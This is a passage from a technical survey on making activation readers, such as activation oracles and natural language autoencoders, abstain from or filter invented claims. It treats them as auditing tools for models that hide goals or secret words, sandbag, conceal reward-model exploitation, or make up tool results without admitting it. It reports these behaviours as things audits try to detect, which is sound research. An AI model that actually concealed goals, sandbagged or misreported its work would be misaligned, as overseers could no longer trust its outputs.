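This is above zero when $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. So answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is higher than $t$. Chow's rule gives the same cut-off when the penalty for abstaining is $c = 1-t$.

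With $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer costs 9 points.

| Probability that the answer is right | Average points for answering | Better reply |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −4.0 | "unknown" |
| 80% | −1.0 | "unknown" |
| 90% | 0 | Either |
| 95% | +0.5 | Answer |
| 99% | +0.9 | Answer |

In the example of the two models, the one that guesses would now score 70 − 270 = −200 points, and the one that declines would still score 60. The penalty is 1 at $t = 0.5$ and 3 at $t = 0.75$, although the paper gives the second value as 2. At $t = 0$ there is no penalty, so the grading is right-or-wrong again.

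For an activation reader, $p$ again accounts for the chance that there is nothing to find. At the 47% from the earlier example, where half of the targets have no secret, answering loses 4.3 points on average. The reader learns to abstain from this reward only if the training data include examples where the information is absent. Without them, it would learn to answer in every such case.

The reward also teaches the reader to say "unknown" when information is present but the reader can't extract it. Guessing at such items loses points and saying "unknown" doesn't, so nobody has to label them in advance. As the reader improves, answering them starts to earn more reward than saying "unknown".

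A strict penalty for wrong answers can teach a reader early in training to say "unknown" to every question. With $t = 0.9$, a reader earns a positive total only if fewer than 10% of the answers it gives are wrong, so one that is wrong about half the time can improve its score by never answering. It may then stop learning under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method that samples several replies to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Once every sampled reply is "unknown", the scores are all equal and the reader has nothing to learn from. Starting with a low $t$ and raising it as accuracy improves might avoid this, but nobody appears to have tested it on a reader.

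Kalai and colleagues propose stating the target $t$ in the prompt so that one model can serve users with different needs. The model behaves correctly if it says "I don't know" exactly when its chance of being right is below $t$, which an evaluator can check by comparing error rates at several values of $t$. An auditor could then ask the same reader for leads at $t = 0.5$ and for findings at $t = 0.9$. An instruction without matching training is unlikely to be enough. When Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for one author's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

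### What better questions did for oracles

Bauer and colleagues reduced the pressure to guess by changing the questions. They criticize the LatentQA data because the activations often don't seem to contain the answers to its questions, so training on it may directly reward guessing. They replaced its questions with the ones described earlier, which ask about the second part of the target's reasoning and should be answerable from the activations of the first. The instructions also call for questions that are hard to answer from the text of the first part alone.

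They measured the effect with a benchmark on which chance performance scores zero. The original recipe scored 0.244. Replacing only the LatentQA questions raised this to 0.310, the largest gain from any single change. Replacing only the web text in the context-prediction task with the target's own writing gave 0.274. The full recipe, which also supplies activations from five neighboring layers and doubles the injection strength, scored 0.435.

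The recipe also reduced false claims, raising the oracle's score on a hallucination measure, where higher is better, from 68.8% to 84.6%. The new questions initially lowered this score, which Bauer and colleagues attributed to the oracle making more specific claims that a judge could mark as false. Doubling the injection strength raised it from 79% to 85%. A stronger injection may make it harder for the reader to ignore the activation and rely on what usually follows such a question. Supplying activations from more positions also reduced hallucination, roughly in proportion to their number.

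None of this taught the oracle to abstain. The recipe leaves unanswerable questions out of the training data instead of labelling them "unknown", so the data still contains no case where "unknown" is the right answer. The hallucination score averages four tests: whether a description is obviously wrong, whether it names the right kind of problem, whether it finds missing information, and whether it predicts a hidden number. An oracle can improve on all four by reading activations more accurately while still answering every question.

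The questions this method rejects would also make poor absent items, because a language model's judgment that an activation lacks the answer doesn't prove that it does. Bauer and colleagues warn that language models aren't good at writing questions for oracles or judging the replies.

This weakness also hurt their attempts at further training. They tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows the model a preferred reply $z^+$ and a rejected reply $z^-$ to the same input $x$ and lowers

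$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(z^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(z^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p(z^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(z^- \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The training was meant to make the oracle follow instructions better and to reduce hallucination and vagueness. But it was unstable and often ended in mode collapse, where a model gives much the same output whatever the input. The judge model couldn't reliably tell good replies from bad ones, even with explicit criteria.

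They also tried GRPO-style reinforcement learning. The judge scored answers on whether they changed when the activations came from a different context, were specific, added insight, avoided obvious errors, and followed instructions. Some test scores rose and others fell, with no clear overall gain. These criteria discourage abstention, because "unknown" is neither specific nor insightful, even when it is the only correct answer.

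The judge's task would be much easier if we knew how the absent items were constructed. If the target never learned where Gravos Brixuna comes from, "unknown" is right and any country is wrong, so a program can check the reply by comparing strings. In DPO, "unknown" would be the preferred reply and "Veloria" the rejected one for the absent item, and the reverse for the matching present item. Whether this would prevent the collapse is an open question.

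### Separating reading from answering

Zhao and colleagues take a different approach with their method AVPO, from September 2026. One model tries to reconstruct the source text from an activation without seeing any question. A separate model, which gets no further training, then answers the question using only the reconstruction. If the reconstruction doesn't mention a date, the second model can decline to give one, as a chat model would with any passage that lacks the answer.

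The first model is trained with supervised reconstruction, then several rounds of DPO. In each round, it generates eight reconstructions per activation, and a reward determines which become the preferred and rejected examples. The reward combines how well a reconstruction supports an answer about the text's gist (35%), how well it supports an answer about a detail (35%), and how well its names and numbers match the source (30%).

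Preference training improved the answers and lowered the answer rate, shown here for activations from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Reader | Answer rate | Average score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 99.9% | 0.423 |
| LatentQA | 100% | 0.475 |
| AVPO before DPO | 97.1% | 0.458 |
| AVPO after one round | 95.1% | 0.511 |
| AVPO after four rounds | 92.9% | 0.608 |
| AVPO after four rounds, smaller Qwen3-4B reader | 88.9% | 0.624 |

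The lower answer rate is not evidence that AVPO learned to abstain. When the second model refuses to answer, the gist or detail score is zero, so a guess can never score lower than a refusal. Zhao and colleagues also treat a higher answer rate as better. Their questions come from the source texts, so the text behind each activation always contains the answer, and the test can't measure whether the reader abstains when the answer is absent. Some refusals may result from damaged text. After four rounds, 28% of the reconstructions in the fifth row consisted largely of repeated phrases, compared with 0.6% before DPO.

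A test on 250 one-sentence patient summaries, each of which states a name, gives better evidence of restraint. The activation oracle gave the right name for 1% of the summaries and made one up for 99%. The LatentQA reader was right for 9% and made up a name for 90%. After four rounds, AVPO was right for 3% and made up a name for 10%, so in most cases it gave no name. Before DPO, it made up a name for 6%, so the restraint seems to come from separating the two tasks or from training on reconstruction, not from the preference training.

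On the same summaries, however, DPO reduced the share of patients whose sex AVPO reported correctly from 96% to 70%, the same score as a model that sees no text. A reader's overall score can therefore rise even as it becomes worse at reporting information that it previously read well.

Explicitly rejecting bad examples helped raise the average score. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-4B, DPO raised the gist score from 0.254 to 0.334, while fine-tuning on only the preferred reconstructions raised it to 0.257. This supports using false answers as rejected examples in abstention training too. Zhao and colleagues may have avoided the collapse that Bauer and colleagues saw because Zhao's judge could compare each answer with the source text.

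For an auditor, AVPO's main limitation is that it is designed for text inversion, so the first model doesn't learn to write a hidden word that never appears in the text. The second model may then output "unknown" because the reconstruction doesn't include a secret, even if the activation contains one.

### Abstention training in ordinary language models

Prompts can make an ordinary model abstain more often, but they don't make it much better at choosing when to abstain. Wu and colleagues added an instruction about abstaining to a vision-language model's prompt. The model then declined 76% of unanswerable questions, up from 29%, but 57% of its abstentions were justified, down from 77%. Its accuracy at telling answerable from unanswerable questions stayed near 60%.

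Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, but the answer rate is hard to control. One such method, TruthRL, gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $r$ for abstaining. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, answering has the higher expected reward when $p - (1-p) > r$, or $p > (1+r)/2$. Zhang and colleagues trained models with three values of $r$, which should have moved this cut-off from 25% to 75%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the answer rates on three sets of factual questions hardly changed.

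| Points for abstaining | Answering pays above | NQ | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 51.7% | 19.5% | 73.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 50.6% | 19.7% | 72.7% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 47.0% | 23.2% | 72.7% |

On PopQA, the model answered more often when abstaining earned a higher reward. Across three models and three datasets, the answer rate varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine cases. Zhang and colleagues cite Che and colleagues, who trace such behavior to a learning signal that fades during training. The reward $-t/(1-t)$ defines the right cut-off, but these results suggest that training may not reach it. A developer should therefore measure the reader's error rate, since it may not equal $1-t$.

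Abstention can also fail to carry over to new kinds of questions. Zhou and colleagues tested their models on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, and 1,531 of the test questions had no answer.

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, original | 1,266 (83%) | 1,047 |
| After supervised training | 1,052 (69%) | 665 |
| After reinforcement learning | 11 (0.7%) | 4 |
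| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 193 (13%) | 19 |
| After supervised training | 1,062 (69%) | 330 |

Reinforcement learning on the easier time questions increased correct abstentions on those questions, but the same model almost never declined to answer on SQuAD. Supervised training carried over somewhat in the larger model, which declined far more of the unanswerable questions. It also declined 330 answerable ones, up from 19, so part of the gain came from declining too often.

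Other methods transfer better. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains a model to verify its own answers, using only trivia questions from one dataset. The model also made fewer false claims on other datasets, and it answered more of the questions it could get right than a competing method, KP, did. On unfamiliar data, KP often kept its precision but withheld many more correct answers. *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL* (Yang et al., 2026) also reports good results on new domains. Earlier work had reduced false answers by adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs. CASAL builds this effect into the weights of one part of a single layer. Yang et al. report that this cut hallucination by about 30% to 40% on several sets of short questions.

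These successes concern what a model itself knows. An activation reader has to judge what another model's activations contain, so whether abstention transfers from one target to another needs to be tested separately.

### Training for accuracy and abstaining by threshold

A developer could also train the reader only to answer well and leave abstention to a confidence threshold. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches at equal answer rates. They split the selective error $R$ at answer rate $\phi$ into

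$$R = \frac{r_0}{\phi} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-\phi}{\phi}\,G_{\text{dis}},$$

where $r_0$ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the number of answers that training corrected, minus the number it spoiled, as a share of the answers given. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of withheld questions that the original model had answered wrongly.

Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong and then learns to withhold 300 answers, 250 of which were wrong. Of the 700 answers it still gives, 150 are wrong, an error rate of 21%. Suppose a second model withholds the same 300 answers, but its training also corrects a net 35 of the remaining ones. It gives 115 wrong answers, an error rate of 16%. The difference comes entirely from more accurate answers, though it could be mistaken for better abstention.

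Of the questions that the TruthRL-trained model declined to answer, the original model had got an average of 84.3% wrong. A threshold on the original model's confidence, measured by whether its sampled answers agreed in meaning, did just as well at 84.6%. A threshold on the answer's average log-probability reached only 59.5%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models for accuracy alone and added a probe that predicts from a model's internal states whether its answer is right. When the methods answered the same share of questions, this approach's average error was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's. It beat TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, so its advantage over that method is modest. Accuracy training weakened some models' own confidence signals, but refitting the probe after training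 largely made up for this.

All the test questions had answers, so the comparison doesn't show how a threshold would handle empty activations, where stock answers can pass an agreement cut-off. A probe inside the reader could do better if it were also trained on absent items, and the matched pairs provide the labels. Training the probe would take much less compute than retraining the reader and would leave the cut-off adjustable. A reader trained to say "unknown" is less flexible, because a threshold can withhold more of its answers but can't recover those the reader declined to give.

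## Abstaining claim by claim in free descriptions

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a short description without being asked a question, so it can't abstain by answering "unknown". The description may contain ten claims, some right and others invented. For an NLA, abstaining means leaving out the unsupported claims, or marking them so that an auditor doesn't rely on them.

In an example from *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the target had read that Jonn Hart is the stage name of a man whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description instead gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. An abstaining NLA would have written only that the text gives somebody's real name.

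### What the training rewards

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train an NLA in two stages. In the first, called the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the features a language model would probably use to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the lists. Without this stage, the verbalizer wrote nonsense.

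The second stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions $z$ of the same activation $h$, scaled to length 1. A description earns a higher reward when the squared distance between $h$ and the reconstructor's output $\hat h(z)$ is smaller. Training makes the better-scoring descriptions more likely, and a penalty keeps the writing close to the style of the warm start. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions.

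Progress is usually reported as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 0 if the reconstructions are no better than always predicting the average activation and 1 if they are perfect. FVE was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

This reward doesn't compare the description with the text. Suppose an activation comes from a Korean court chronicle that doesn't name a king. The description "a text about Korean history" leads to a squared error of 0.5. The description "a text about King Jungjong" leads to an error of 0.4, because in training that name mostly appeared with activations from court chronicles, so the false description gets the higher reward. The reward also doesn't penalize false claims that have no effect on the reconstruction, except that they take up space in the description.

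In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) mainly object that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. The description may still be wrong about what the activation represents.

An experiment by Zhang and Turner (2026), which Lek and colleagues cite, shows that an NLA can reconstruct activations well while making mostly false claims. They gave one NLA a normal warm start and another a warm start on deliberately false statements. After reinforcement learning, the second reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the first, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible, meaning untrue of the text. About 92% of the normal NLA's claims were also implausible. The false statements usually still quoted the last token correctly and stayed close to the topic, which may be enough to rebuild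 most of the activation.

### How much of a description is invented

In their May 2026 analysis, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 then split the descriptions into claims and checked each one against the text. The text supported claims about themes more often (64%) than claims about named entities (28%) or details (24%), according to figures given by Zhang and Turner. Most of the false claims were at least related to the text. For example, one description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a Korean chronicle, when the text was about Korean historical records but didn't mention that work.

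In September 2026, Lek and colleagues tested the NLAs that Anthropic had released for four open models. One judge model compared each claim with the source text. Another was given only the description and answered questions about the source text, such as its topic or tense.

| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the description they take up | Questions about the text answered correctly |
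|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% |

So a description can be useful even when most of its claims lack support, because one that invents a king still shows that the text is about Korean history. Unsupported claims also aren't always false, since the judge used the label "unsupported" for any claim that the text neither states nor implies. It skipped predictions about later text and claims about hidden computation.

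Lek and colleagues also trained new NLAs for three models and tracked an index that combines the share of unsupported claims with the number of writing defects. The index rose with FVE during training, with correlations of 0.78, 0.90 and 0.96 for the three models. Any two quantities that rise during the same training run will correlate, so this doesn't prove that better reconstruction causes confabulation, and Lek and colleagues leave open whether the two must go together. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training for the Claude NLAs. Neither group saw confabulation fall, so longer training with the same reward is unlikely to solve the problem.

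### Recurrence across neighbouring tokens

An auditor who has a finished NLA can still filter its claims, for example by checking which ones recur. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions repeated each claim about the final token. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. They use this as a rule of thumb with no known error rate, together with reading for themes.

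The count could serve as the confidence score in conformal factuality, which deletes claims that score below a calibrated threshold. That method's guarantee would cover only the kinds of claims that the tester can label, in practice mostly claims about the text.

Recurrence works badly for information that appears at only one position. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that descriptions in the secret-word game mention the word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. A filter that requires repetition would delete the most important true claim. Recurrence would help in another of their tests, where the target invented a fact, such as the result of a failed database lookup, and the descriptions were about equally likely to reveal the invention at any token of the invented passage.

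The filter can also let false claims through, because neighbouring activations share most of their context and the NLA may repeat the same error from one token to the next. Each description can be about 500 tokens long, so checking ten positions can mean generating up to about 5,000 tokens.

### Deleting a claim and measuring the reconstruction

The second filter removes one claim $c$ from the description and measures how much the reconstruction error grows:

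$$\Delta(c) = \lVert h - \hat h(z \text{ without } c) \rVert^2 - \lVert h - \hat h(z) \rVert^2.$$

If the claim reflects something in the activation, deleting it should increase the error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, on average, deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but related claims increased it more than deleting unrelated ones. But the results for individual texts were noisy, and the researchers call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier".

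One reason for the weakness is redundancy. If two sentences both convey that the text is about Korea, deleting either one may change little, even though both are true. Another reason is the position of a claim. The post *some observations about nla explanations* (2026) tested the NLA for Gemma 3 12B, which usually writes three paragraphs and describes the final token in the last one. Removing that paragraph increased the error far more than removing the other two together. A claim about the final token may therefore pass the filter because of its subject, while a true claim about the rest of the text fails.

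*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) used a related test that replaces a claim with a false alternative instead of deleting it. The reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. This is a lower bound, because a control test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Even so, a strict cut-off on the test's score would remove nearly every specific claim, whether true or false.

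The opposite error, in which a false claim looks well supported, also occurs. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories whose facts were all known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, which are false wordings that the reconstructor had learned to use as signals. Deleting such a claim therefore damages the reconstruction even though the claim is false.

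A second reconstructor that had never trained with that verbalizer exposed the codes. For the affected kinds of fact, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while the reconstruction still depended on true claims. Auditors should therefore run the deletion check with a separately trained reconstructor. Private codes may be less of a problem in the large NLAs, where Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly.

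A probe reads the activation directly, so it doesn't need the reconstructor. In the artificial stories, Dingeto flagged a claim when a probe contradicted it with more than 90% confidence. Every flag was correct, but the check caught only 27 of 733 false claims about facts the activation could have held, because few of these facts were easy to decode.

Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model so that chosen facts stay easy to decode. On Pythia-160M, a very small language model, a probe ranked the NLA's true claims above its false ones 96.5% of the time with this training, compared with 82.3% without it. The method only covers facts that the developer chose in advance, so it can't verify a hidden goal that nobody anticipated.

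### Retreating to a less specific claim

A filter can replace "the text mentions King Jungjong" with "the text concerns the Joseon dynasty" instead of deleting it. Support is 64% for themes and 24% for details, which suggests that this is the most effective simple filter, at least for claims about the text.

Suppose a description makes two claims about themes, three about entities and five about details. At the shares above, the text supports about 3.3 of the ten. Keeping only the two theme claims raises the expected share of supported claims from 33% to 64%, but more than a third are still unsupported, and any correct claims about entities and details are lost.

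Those figures come from claims that the NLA itself wrote as themes. Nobody appears to have measured how often a false detail becomes true when a program rewrites it more broadly. The broader version should often be true when the detail is at least related to the text.

A filter can also make a description too vague. Zhao and colleagues use the example of a text about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards, hosted by Carl Reiner. "An award ceremony was held" is true but omits nearly everything that distinguishes the text. A scorer should put claims this broad in the same separate category as the vague replies of activation oracles.

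### Rewarding partial information with Flow-NLA

Changing the reward may work better than filtering afterwards. Lek and colleagues show that the standard reward can give no credit for a true but incomplete description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right $(1,0)$, left $(-1,0)$, up $(0,1)$ or down $(0,-1)$, and the reconstructor must return a single vector of length 1.

Without a description, it might always return "right". The squared errors for the four cases are then 0, 4, 2 and 2, with an average of 2. Now suppose the description correctly says that the direction is horizontal. Only right and left remain, with errors of 0 and 4, so the average is still 2. No other choice does better. In general, the lowest possible average error is

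$$2 - 2\lVert \mu(z) \rVert,$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the mean of all activations that fit the description. Right and left cancel out, just as all four directions do, so ruling out half of the possibilities earns no reward.

Their method, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, $x = a h + b\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $a^2 + b^2 = 1$. The reconstructor must estimate the noise. Suppose the true direction is right and the noisy copy, divided by $a$, lies at $(0.55, 0.50)$. With a noise ratio $b/a$ of 0.6, the probabilities are as follows.

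| Description | Right | Up | Left | Down | Best estimate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 44% | 2% | 3% | (0.48, 0.41) | 0.44 |
| "Horizontal" | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0% | (0.91, 0) | 0.01 |

The noisy copy nearly rules out left and down but can't separate right from up. The description rules out up, so the error almost disappears. With very little noise, the copy would reveal the answer without a description, and with nothing but noise the task would be the old one again. The reward therefore adds up the errors over many noise levels:

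$$R(h,z) = -\frac{1}{2}\int_{-8}^{8} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \hat\epsilon(x_\lambda, \lambda, z) \rVert^2 \, d\lambda, \qquad \lambda = \log\frac{a^2}{b^2}.$$

Here $\hat\epsilon$ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise. In the example, "horizontal" scores about $\log 2$, or one bit, more than an uninformative description because it cuts four possibilities to two. This is useful for abstention because an NLA can get credit for the part it can identify without naming an exact direction.

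Lek and colleagues compared Flow-NLA with the standard reward on three target models.

| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard reward | The same, Flow-NLA | Questions about the text answered correctly, standard reward | The same, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

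The descriptions stayed roughly as informative about the text. Predictions of whether the target would answer, refuse or ask for clarification got slightly worse for Qwen and Apertus and slightly better for Gemma. Late in training, the share of unsupported claims was near or below its level after the warm start, whereas the standard reward had raised it by up to 11 percentage points.

Still, at least six in ten claims lacked support even in the best case. The new reward doesn't use the text either, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may still reward unsupported wording. They also caution that other differences between the runs make it hard to attribute the results to the reward alone.

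### Rewarding claims that match the text

A more direct approach is to check the facts during training. Bazzani and Mossing first trained an NLA for Qwen3-8B for 500 steps in the usual way, with some additional activations as input. For another 50 steps, they added a reward from Claude Opus 4.8. This judge saw the text before the activation and four sampled continuations, and it scored each description from 1 to 9 for accuracy. For a score $s$, the reward rose by

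$$\beta\,\frac{s-5}{4},$$

with $\beta$ set so that the judge accounted for about half of the variation in reward. The accuracy of claims about the text improved substantially.

Applying a similar reward throughout training reduced the NLA's false claims, mainly by making its descriptions vague. For a text about a Korean Language Program event, the ordinary NLA invented links to Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the fact-checked one described an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting". The less specific description would be the right reply if the activation didn't contain the details. But the judge compares the description only with the text, and this comparison doesn't show whether a missing detail was absent from the activation or the NLA failed to extract it. With the short version of the training, vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6 on the judge's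 scale.

A reward can also check facts without a judge. The names-and-numbers part of the AVPO reward from Zhao and colleagues is an F1 score, which combines the share of the output's names and numbers that are right with the share of the source's names and numbers that the output includes. Suppose the source contains "Carl Reiner" and "2002". Writing only "Carl Reiner" scores 0.67. Adding the right year raises the score to 1, while adding a wrong year lowers it to 0.5. Leaving out the year is therefore better only if the chance of getting it right is below one third. Writing no names or numbers scores zero, so this part of the reward never favors leaving them all out. An auditor who wants a stricter standard would have to increase the penalty for wrong names, as with the confidence target for question answering.

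Rewarding claims for their effect on the reconstruction is less promising. Dingeto tried this in two ways. Both raised the score used in training, but the gains came from merging and rearranging sentences, and a separate check of individual claims showed no improvement.

### True claims that the text can't confirm

Auditors use NLAs mainly to learn things that the text doesn't reveal. A reward based on checking claims against the text might train an NLA to stop reporting those things. Lek and colleagues themselves warn that such supervision would bias descriptions away from information found only in the activations.

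Bazzani and Mossing collected English essays by native speakers of nine different languages and removed those that revealed the writer's native language. Under almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B identified that language more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the essays. A claim such as "The writer's first language is Japanese" can therefore be true and useful even if no sentence in the essay supports it.

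The damage the reward does depends on how it treats claims the judge can't check. Suppose a description makes four claims about the text, three of them right, and two claims about what the model is thinking. If the judge counts the last two as wrong, the score is 3 out of 6, and the NLA can raise it to 3 out of 4 by deleting them. If the judge ignores them, the score is 3 out of 4 either way, so the NLA has no incentive to delete them or to make them true.

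Bazzani and Mossing chose the second option. They tell the judge that claims about the model's inner state "earn nothing and cost nothing". Some pressure to drop such claims remains, however, because the judge is also told to give the lowest score to descriptions that are mostly invented, wrong or uncheckable. Descriptions are also limited to 150 tokens, so an uncheckable claim takes space from one that could earn credit.

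After the fact-checking phase, the NLA was less likely to mention a concept that the experimenters had injected into the activations, which is consistent with the objection. But Bazzani and Mossing saw no meaningful decline on their other tests, including naming the secret word and identifying a writer's native language. A short phase at the end of training seems to do limited harm, but these results don't show that a longer one would be safe.

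A better reward would also score claims about the target whose truth is known from how the test was built. In one test, a required tool is broken and Qwen invents the missing value without admitting it. Some descriptions reveal this with phrases such as "mock license records", and the judge wrongly reported an invention in only about 1% of descriptions from honest transcripts. A reward could treat "the value is made up" as true for transcripts where Qwen invents the value and false for honest ones. This would apply matched pairs to free descriptions, but no published work appears to have trained an NLA this way.

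Beliefs and intentions, including a belief that the model is being tested, are harder to check because they have no labels. An auditor can instead edit the description and see whether the target's behavior changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number, and the NLA described the reward. They changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the target's activation. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did, although the model's original behavior was sensitive to small changes in the setup.

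Šekrst and Geld accept that this links the internal state to the choice. But they point out that the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output, since all three would respond to the same edit. So here too, the auditor should claim only that the activation contains information about the reward and that changing the activation affects the answer.

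| Kind of claim | Best available check | What to do if the claim fails or nobody can check it |
|---|---|---|
| What the text contains | Compare it with the source text | Delete it or make it less specific |
| What the target will write next | Sample continuations from the target | Delete it if they contradict it |
| A fact chosen in advance | Train a probe on the activation | Flag it if the probe contradicts it; otherwise mark it "unverified" |
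| A belief or intention | Edit the description and observe the target's behavior | Mark it "unverified" and treat it as a lead |

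## Building distribution-shift tests for safety-relevant questions

Claims about a model's goals and beliefs matter most in an audit, but they are the hardest to label. A tester can make thousands of items about secret words or invented people. Models with a known hidden goal are much rarer, and nobody can confirm that a model believes it is being tested. Developers will therefore tune most abstaining readers on questions that are easy to label, then use them on questions about goals and beliefs.

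A distribution-shift test measures whether abstention survives that move. It has four steps:

1. List the ways in which the audit differs from the calibration set, and change one at a time.
2. For each safety question, build matched items with and without the property.
3. Fix the threshold before running the test.
4. Report the error rates for every condition separately.

### Changing one thing at a time

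| Shift | In the calibration set | In the changed condition |
|---|---|---|
| Question wording | "Which goal is this model hiding?" | A paraphrase, or a question that suggests an answer |
| Topic | Harmless goals, such as promoting an airline | Goals such as avoiding human oversight |
| Token position and layer | The token that opens the assistant's turn, at the middle layer | A token later in the reply, or a later layer |
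| Fine-tuned target | Copies made with one training recipe | Copies made with another recipe |
| Model version | The version that supplied the reader's training data | Its successor |
| Transcript length | One short exchange | An agent's transcript with thousands of tokens of tool use |

If the tester changes the topic and the model version together and false answers rise, the tester can't tell which change caused the rise. Testing every combination of six changes would take 64 conditions. Changing one at a time takes only seven, including the baseline, but misses effects that appear only when changes are combined. Zhao and colleagues found one such effect. Their reader improved steadily toward the later layers on some kinds of text, but leveled off or fluctuated after the middle layers on others. Adding one condition that combines several of the changes takes little extra work and helps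 guard against missing such effects.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned NLA verbalizers to answer questions, simple rewordings moved the resulting oracles' scores by up to 10%. One of their tests is about sandbagging, where a model deliberately gives a poor answer. "Why did the assistant answer with this?" leaves the reason open, while "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" suggests one. Suggestive questions are risky for abstention because a reader that finds nothing in the activations can agree instead of abstaining.

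*Building Better Activation Oracles* notes that AUC depends much less on wording than accuracy does. This suggests that rewording raises or lowers the scores of all items together, which preserves their ranking but makes a threshold chosen for the old wording unsuitable. The tester should write several wordings in advance, some neutral and some suggestive, and report the results for each.

The effect of a new topic depends on what the question asks for. Zhao and colleagues tested their readers on 250 harmful requests in ten categories and on the 250 patient summaries for which most readers invented names. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 and includes, for reference, a model that sees no text and a model that sees all of it.

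| Question | Activation oracle | LatentQA | AVPO before DPO | AVPO after four rounds | No text | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent of a harmful request | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| Category of harm | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Patient's main complaint | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| Key clinical finding | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
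| Patient's age, within two years | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Preference training (DPO) raised AVPO's average over these five rows from 0.48 to 0.49. A tester who saw only the average would have missed the drop in its score for age from 0.49 to 0.27, which is not far above the score without any text.

The test also has few items where the requested information is absent. Every harmful request has an intent, and every summary states an age. Only 187 of the summaries contain a key finding, and Zhao and colleagues exclude the other 63 when they score key findings. Those 63 could have tested abstention, since any finding a reader reports for them is false.

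The choice of layer seems to matter more for safety questions than for easy ones. The oracles from Karvonen and colleagues classified text about equally well with activations from a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the target model. On three tests with models trained to keep secrets, the oracles did worse with activations from three quarters of the way through than from half. A developer who compared layers only on sentiment or topic would have missed this difference.

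Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a similar effect on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Reward models score a language model's answers during training, and this version exploits biases it believes they have while concealing that it does so. An NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned these biases. NLAs trained on activations from two thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific habits but not the reason for them.

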